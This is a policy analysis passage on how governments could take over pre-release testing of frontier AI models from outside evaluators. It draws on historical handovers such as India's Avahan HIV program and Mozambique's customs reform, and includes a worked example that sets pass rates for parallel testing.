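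The government responded in 2025 with new leadership, a fast-track process and plans for more than 100 extra staff. In January 2026 it moved the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety agency that had set it up. A trial on a few buildings, before the regulator became responsible for all of them, might have revealed the problems that these measures addressed.

### Measuring readiness in India

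The best study of a handover concerns HIV prevention, a service rather than a regulatory function. In 2003 the Gates Foundation started Avahan, a program that grew to serve about 300,000 people at high risk of HIV in six Indian states. Local nonprofits provided condoms, advice from peers and treatment for sexually transmitted infections. The foundation discussed a handover as early as 2005 and agreed on a timetable with the government in 2009.

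Bennett, Singh and colleagues (2015), in *Transitioning a Large Scale HIV/AIDS Prevention Program to Local Stakeholders*, followed the handover while it was happening. The government took over funding and supervision, but much the same nonprofits continued to do the work, now under government contracts. The roughly 200 local programs moved in three rounds:

| Round | Share of programs | Preparation before the handover | Managers who said it went smoothly |
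|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10% | 1 to 3 months | Not surveyed |
| 2011 | 20% | 6 months on average | 79% |
| 2012 | 70% | 9 months on average | 93% |

The first round went badly, but the mistakes affected only a tenth of the programs. Government contracts often arrived months late, leaving programs short of money and supplies, and some peer educators didn't know a handover was taking place. The foundation and the government had two years to fix these problems before the next round. They appointed managers for the transition, built up reserves of condoms and medicines, and agreed in advance on what help the foundation's partners would give after the handover.

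Just before the second and third rounds, the researchers surveyed the managers of 80 programs. They asked how many staff had received training for the handover and whether the program already followed the government's rules on treatment, reporting, staffing, budgets and purchasing. They judged the government's commitment separately, from its policies and budgets.

The survey could show where trouble was likely. In the 2012 round, all the programs surveyed in three states used the government's reporting forms, but only two of the seven in Tamil Nadu did. The scores also needed interpretation. None of the 16 programs surveyed in Andhra Pradesh that year bought medicines for infections through the government's channels, but managers explained that they had reserves to use up first, so the low score partly reflected good preparation.

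About a year after the handover, Bennett and colleagues returned to 70 of the programs. Most managers said their program had changed significantly. Most of those who noticed a change in supervision or the use of data thought it was for the better, but nobody who noticed a change in the timing of funds or the flexibility of management thought so. About 30 percent of programs had run out of condoms or medicines at some point. The number of people peer educators reached stayed steady for at least six months.

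The people using the service were less satisfied than the managers. Many missed the general health care that Avahan had provided and resented the government's focus on HIV testing. Small cuts, such as ending the money for tea at meetings, did surprising damage to morale.

Bennett and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't show that the longer preparation caused the smoother handovers. They measured whether the programs were ready to join the government's system but did not evaluate Avahan's efforts to strengthen the government itself. India was an unusually capable recipient. It already funded about 1,200 similar programs in 2009 and had promised to quadruple its spending on HIV. A country without such a system would need something more like the WHO's benchmark, which tests the regulator that will receive the function.

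### Conditions that recur

| Function | Outside body | Planned end | Condition for the handover | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory safety, Bangladesh | The Accord | 2018, then up to three years later | Five tests of the government's ability, until a court set a date | A council of factory owners, brands and unions | Inspections continued, but critics doubt the council's independence |
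| Customs, Mozambique | Crown Agents | End of 1999; actually mid-2005 | Local managers able to take charge | The customs service | Revenue rose, but bribery remained common |
| Control of spending, Liberia | GEMAP's foreign co-signers | Completion of debt relief | Better financial management | The agencies that already did the work | Budgeting improved, but the central bank later broke the rules |
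| Vetting medicines, worldwide | The WHO | None | A graded benchmark | National regulators, one at a time | 56 of 194 countries had reached level 3 or 4 by April 2022 |
| Audit oversight, United States | The accounting profession | None before the 2002 law | The SEC's finding that the board was ready | A public board under the SEC | Audits probably improved, but KPMG obtained secret inspection lists |
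| High-rise approvals, England | Private inspectors, alongside councils | None before the 2022 law | A start date | The Building Safety Regulator | Long delays |
| HIV prevention, India | The Gates Foundation's Avahan | 2009 to 2012, in three rounds | An agreed timetable and preparation | Government AIDS agencies | Coverage held up, but money often arrived late |

Handovers went more smoothly where the people who did the work stayed in their jobs. India kept Avahan's nonprofits and Bangladesh's council kept the Accord's engineers, while England's new regulator had to borrow experts. The FAA could likewise take certification tasks back from Boeing because it still employed inspectors who knew how to do them. Keeping the staff preserves skills but does not ensure independence, as the dispute in Bangladesh shows.

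A fixed handover date helped only if somebody prepared for it. Mozambique's deadline passed before local managers were ready, and the court in Bangladesh set one that the government's agency never met. But without a date, an arrangement can continue indefinitely, as many customs inspection contracts did. The UN mission in Kosovo also had no fixed end date. India's three rounds were a good compromise because they committed one side to leave and the other to take over, while allowing time to correct mistakes.

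The recipient also needed its own money. Congress wrote the American audit board's fees into law, and India's government had already budgeted for HIV prevention. But money wasn't enough. Mozambique's customs service collected far more revenue than before and still had a serious bribery problem.

Governments cooperated more readily when a successful reform brought them something they wanted, such as customs revenue, debt relief or the right to export vaccines. Liberia's experience suggests that cooperation can weaken once the reward has arrived. The WHO's incentive lasts because a country must keep its rating to keep the benefits.

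These patterns are suggestive at best, because they come from only seven cases, which were not chosen at random. Donors have more reason to study and publicize an orderly handover than a failed one, and several of the favorable accounts come from organizations that paid for the work or carried it out. The cases also differ in what counts as success, and it is easier to measure revenue than fires that safer buildings may have prevented.

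State capacity may also explain much of the pattern. India and the United States had staff, money and working institutions before they took over, which made it easier to prepare well. Mozambique and Liberia had few of these advantages, which was why they had accepted outsiders. The evidence that a handover can succeed is therefore weakest for the states that depend most on outside bodies.

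## Terms for a handover in frontier AI

None of the leading American proposals for an outside body includes a plan to hand the body's testing over to the government. Hassabis's framework would become compulsory in its second stage, but the Standards Body would still run the assessment. The signatories of the White House accord only raise the possibility of a later law. Connecticut's pilot comes closer, because the Connecticut General Assembly let the university institute that designs the evaluation ask whether the program should become permanent and, if so, which state agency should run it. However, that agency would supervise private verifiers rather than replace them.

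A legislature that wanted a real handover could write the terms into the law that creates the outside body or into its license. Governments founding an international body could put them in its charter.

### Legal power and access to models

From the beginning, the state should hold the power to stop a model, even while others do the testing, just as the FAA kept its power over certificates while Boeing did the work. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that defied an emergency order from the commerce secretary could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security issue similar orders, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying them.

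The Kill Switch Act would be a poor basis for a regulator to take over pre-release testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. A regulator with only the bill's powers could find a danger in an unreleased model and have no authority to act on it.

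Access is a separate problem. Companies now grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A government that took over METR's tests would not inherit METR's access, which comes from METR's own agreements with developers. Some American proposals would require developers to provide access. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed verifier see a developer's full operations and records, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. This applies to developers that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development over three years. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would make developers give qualified testers and auditors the access they need.

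Neither proposal, as described, covers what happens when the tester changes. A handover clause could give access to whoever lawfully performs a test, rather than to a particular organization, with the same version of the model, on the same day, and with the same safeguards switched off. Kenya could make this a condition of selling a model there, but it could not stop the US government from ordering an American developer to cut off foreign users. Kenya's institute should therefore at least be entitled to keep the records of earlier tests.

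### Staff, test materials and money

Handovers in India and Bangladesh went fairly smoothly, partly because the same people kept doing the work. An AI charter could forbid the outside body from using contracts that stop its testers from joining the regulator, and could require it to lend some of them for a year after the handover. Current texts mostly deal with pay. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have let CAISI hire technical experts at higher salaries, according to Roll Call. That would help CAISI compete for evaluators, but it would not require anyone to lend CAISI the evaluators who knew a particular test.

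The texts handle reports better. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would send its assessment to the developer and the government simultaneously every six months, so the developer could not negotiate softer wording first. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The auditors' full reports will go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the public will get redacted summaries, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Connecticut's verifiers must share data with the Department of Consumer Protection in whatever form its commissioner prescribes.

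But a successor cannot repeat a test from a report alone. It also needs the questions, the scoring rules, the software, the computing budget and the full record of what the model did, including failed attempts. Connecticut's act does not mention these materials, but its wording may be broad enough for the commissioner to demand them. This matters most for the secret tests that Hassabis's Standards Body would eventually write, because a regulator that took over without them would have to start with published ones. The body could deposit an encrypted copy of each test with the government, or with a third party if people worried that officials would leak it.

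The Great American AI Act draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, plus the fees that verifiers pay for licenses. The CAISI bill that a House committee later backed would provide about a fifth of that. Connecticut's department gets no extra money. While it lasts, a handover costs more than either the old arrangement or the new one, because two organizations are doing the same work. The simplest solution is to send developers' fees to whichever organization does the task, and to charge developers extra during the overlap. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. If developers paid into that body, it could switch its payments from a private evaluator to a public one without renegotiating with the developers.

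### A date, a readiness test or a sunset

Who gains from delay depends mostly on what happens if nobody does anything.

With a fixed date, the regulator takes over whether or not it is ready. If the law keeps unreviewed models off the market, a slow regulator costs developers money, which gives them a reason to lobby for a bigger budget for the regulator. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would create the opposite incentive. CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but it could not block one, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A developer in a hurry would therefore benefit from an understaffed CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity.

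With a readiness test, the outside body continues until the regulator shows it can do the work. Delay benefits the outside body, which keeps its income, the finance ministry, which saves money, and any developers that find the outside body lenient. Hassabis's proposed move from voluntary to compulsory assessment has a similar weakness, because it depends on a readiness test with no named judge. Until the assessments passed that test, developers could release a model that had done badly, and they would be helping to design the assessments whose quality was in question. Hassabis expects the change to follow quickly and may want it to, but other developers might not.

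A sunset ends an arrangement on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Connecticut's pilot works this way. Legislators will receive the evaluation by January 31, 2029, and will then have 26 months to act before the program ends. If they do nothing, verification stops and no agency takes it over.

The draft Great American AI Act would have ended the authorities of CAISI, the public body, three years after enactment. Its ban on state laws about how companies build models would also have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). So if Congress had done nothing, federal testing would have lapsed at about the time states could again pass such laws. The timing may have been accidental, but it would have given developers a reason to support renewal.

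| Trigger | If nobody acts | Who gains from delay | What would reduce the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The regulator takes over, ready or not | Developers, if they can sell models the regulator had no time to test | Keep untested models off the market; hold a trial before the date |
| Readiness test | The outside body continues | The outside body, and a government that would rather not pay | A neutral judge and a final date |
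| Sunset unless renewed | The outside body's authority ends | Opponents of testing, if the duty to undergo it ends too | Keep the duty and pass the task to the regulator |

The White House accord also has fixed dates, but they apply to steps the companies take themselves. If a company missed a deadline, no regulator would intervene.

A readiness test combined with a final date seems the best choice. The test would determine how much of the work the regulator did itself, and authority would pass to the regulator by the final date whatever the result. The outside body could then continue any work the regulator had not mastered, but as the regulator's contractor, much as India's nonprofits did under government contracts.

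### Taking the work back early

A government may need to act before any of these triggers occurs, for example if a developer buys the evaluator or the evaluator hides a bad result. Contracts for privately run public services often contain "step-in rights", which let the government take over at short notice. In Connecticut, the commissioner has discretion to revoke a verifier's approval, but the department would then have nobody to do the work unless another verifier took on the clients. To use a step-in right, a government needs up-to-date copies of the tests, immediate access to the models, and a few officials who have already run the tests.

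A government could also abuse the right to take over testing, using it to hide an embarrassing result or punish a company it dislikes. It should therefore have to publish its reasons and defend them before a judge within days. The outside body should remain free to publish any results it already has.

### An illustration of parallel testing

The country, the schedule and the figures in this example are invented. An outside evaluator's tests determine whether a frontier model may go on sale in the country, and a national institute is to take over the testing within 18 months.

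| Months | Outside evaluator | National institute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Tests each new model, and its results count | Receives the tests, records and borrowed staff, and watches |
| 7 to 15 | Tests each new model, and its results still count | Repeats every test without seeing the evaluator's results |
| 16 to 18 | Repeats a sample of the institute's tests | Its results count wherever it has reached the agreed rates |
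| After 18 | Works under contract on tests the institute has not mastered, for a year at most | Holds all the authority |

Suppose ten models come out between months 7 and 15 and each goes through 20 tests, giving 200 results. The evaluator rates 180 results safe and 20 dangerous. The two sides have agreed that the institute must match 95 percent of the evaluator's results.

That rate is too easy to reach. An institute that called everything safe would match 180 of the 200 results, or 90 percent, while missing all 20 dangerous ones. One that matched 178 of the safe results and 12 of the dangerous ones would reach 190 and pass, despite missing eight of the 20 dangerous results. The agreement therefore needs a separate rate for the dangerous results, such as 90 percent, or 18 out of 20.

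Twenty cases are also too few. If each case were independent, an institute that caught only 80 percent of dangers would have about a 21 percent chance of getting at least 18 right. With 60 cases and the same 90 percent requirement, its chance of passing would fall to about 3 percent, while an institute that caught 95 percent would pass about 97 percent of the time. The country would not have to wait for 60 dangers to turn up in new products, because developers could supply versions of their models with the safeguards removed, and the organizers could mix these in without telling either tester which they were. Results from closely related models would not be fully independent, so the real chances would be somewhat less favorable.

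The institute and the evaluator can agree and both be wrong. If the institute finds a danger that the evaluator missed, the disagreement should count in the institute's favor. Another country's institute could re-examine every disputed result, and its verdict would replace the evaluator's in the final score. That second institute would also judge readiness better than the evaluator, which would lose work if the first institute passed.

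### A standard that keeps moving

In this example, the institute has to match tests that will be out of date before the handover ends. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, horizons would double five times during the 18-month handover, growing 32-fold. If the evaluator used eight-hour tasks at the beginning, the equivalent tasks at the end would take a skilled person 256 hours, or more than six working weeks. Someone would also have to pay skilled people to attempt these tasks to find out how long they take.

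The older handovers did not have this problem. A customs officer who learned to value a shipment of cloth in 1999 could still do it in 2005, and a fire door that met the standard one year usually met it the next. India's nonprofits had nine months on average to prepare for the largest round of their handover. In nine months, time horizons would grow almost sixfold. Even if Hassabis's Standards Body updated its tests every quarter, as he suggests, horizons would grow by about 78 percent between updates.

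An institute that passes in month 15 has therefore shown that it can repeat the tests of the past nine months, but not that it can write new ones. The agreement could require the institute to write a third of the new tests during the parallel period and the evaluator to repeat them. The agreement could also require every test to include tasks that the best models still fail, since a test that every model passes no longer measures anything. The institute should have to prove its readiness again each year.

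METR's figure does not measure how much harder a regulator's job becomes, because the danger in biology may grow faster or slower than skill at software, and the trend may not last. A regulator also only has to judge whether a model has completed a 256-hour task, not complete one itself, and it can use other models to help write and mark the tests. It would then rely on products of the companies it regulates, although it could check one developer's model with another's. Private evaluators also have to keep up as models improve, so this difficulty is not a reason to leave the work with them forever. They are probably better placed to keep up, however, if they pay more and hire faster.

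Advance warning would help both. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which two House members proposed in August, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can do AI research without people. CAISI could also ask developers to estimate how much of that work no human reviews. But participation would be voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, and the developers automating fastest might have the most reason to decline.

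### Partial and regional handovers

Many states should not try to take over everything. The World Internet Conference found most of its 24 countries better prepared in institutions than in testing, which suggests handing over the tasks that depend on institutions first. A ministry with no frontier testers could receive incident reports, decide how much risk to accept and order a company to stop selling a model. Illinois, for instance, will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. Even reporting rules need careful drafting. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

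Several countries could set up a shared regulator to take over testing. For example, Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania could jointly pay for one laboratory, while each kept the right to refuse a model that the other two accepted. Their agreement would need to settle how to divide the cost, who chooses the director, and whether a country that leaves can take copies of the tests.

Mutual recognition would be an easier start, because countries could accept each other's results without creating a new authority. Connecticut has allowed for this among American states by requiring its department to recommend legislation on reciprocity where that would be useful. Illinois's audit reports would be an obvious thing to share if its law allowed other states to see the unredacted versions.

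Some tests should perhaps never be handed over. A serious test of whether an AI model can help make biological weapons may contain information that would help someone make such a weapon, and every laboratory that holds a copy is another place it could be stolen from. Most countries would do better to send a trusted expert to watch the test elsewhere and bring home the result. They would then depend on whoever runs the test, but a second or third independent laboratory would reduce that dependence more safely than fifty would.

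Another argument for keeping some testing outside the state is that the government has an interest in the result. France might be reluctant to find fault with Mistral. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, as CNA reported, and four months later forced the company to switch off its best models. A company in that position could reasonably want a second tester that the administration did not control, and so could members of the public worried about favoritism toward the company's rivals.

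The regulator can rely permanently on an outside body's test and still decide whether a model goes on sale. The risk is that governments will call a test too dangerous to take over when it is only difficult or expensive. The charter should therefore name each test that is exempt from the handover, and the outside body should have to justify the exemption again every few years.
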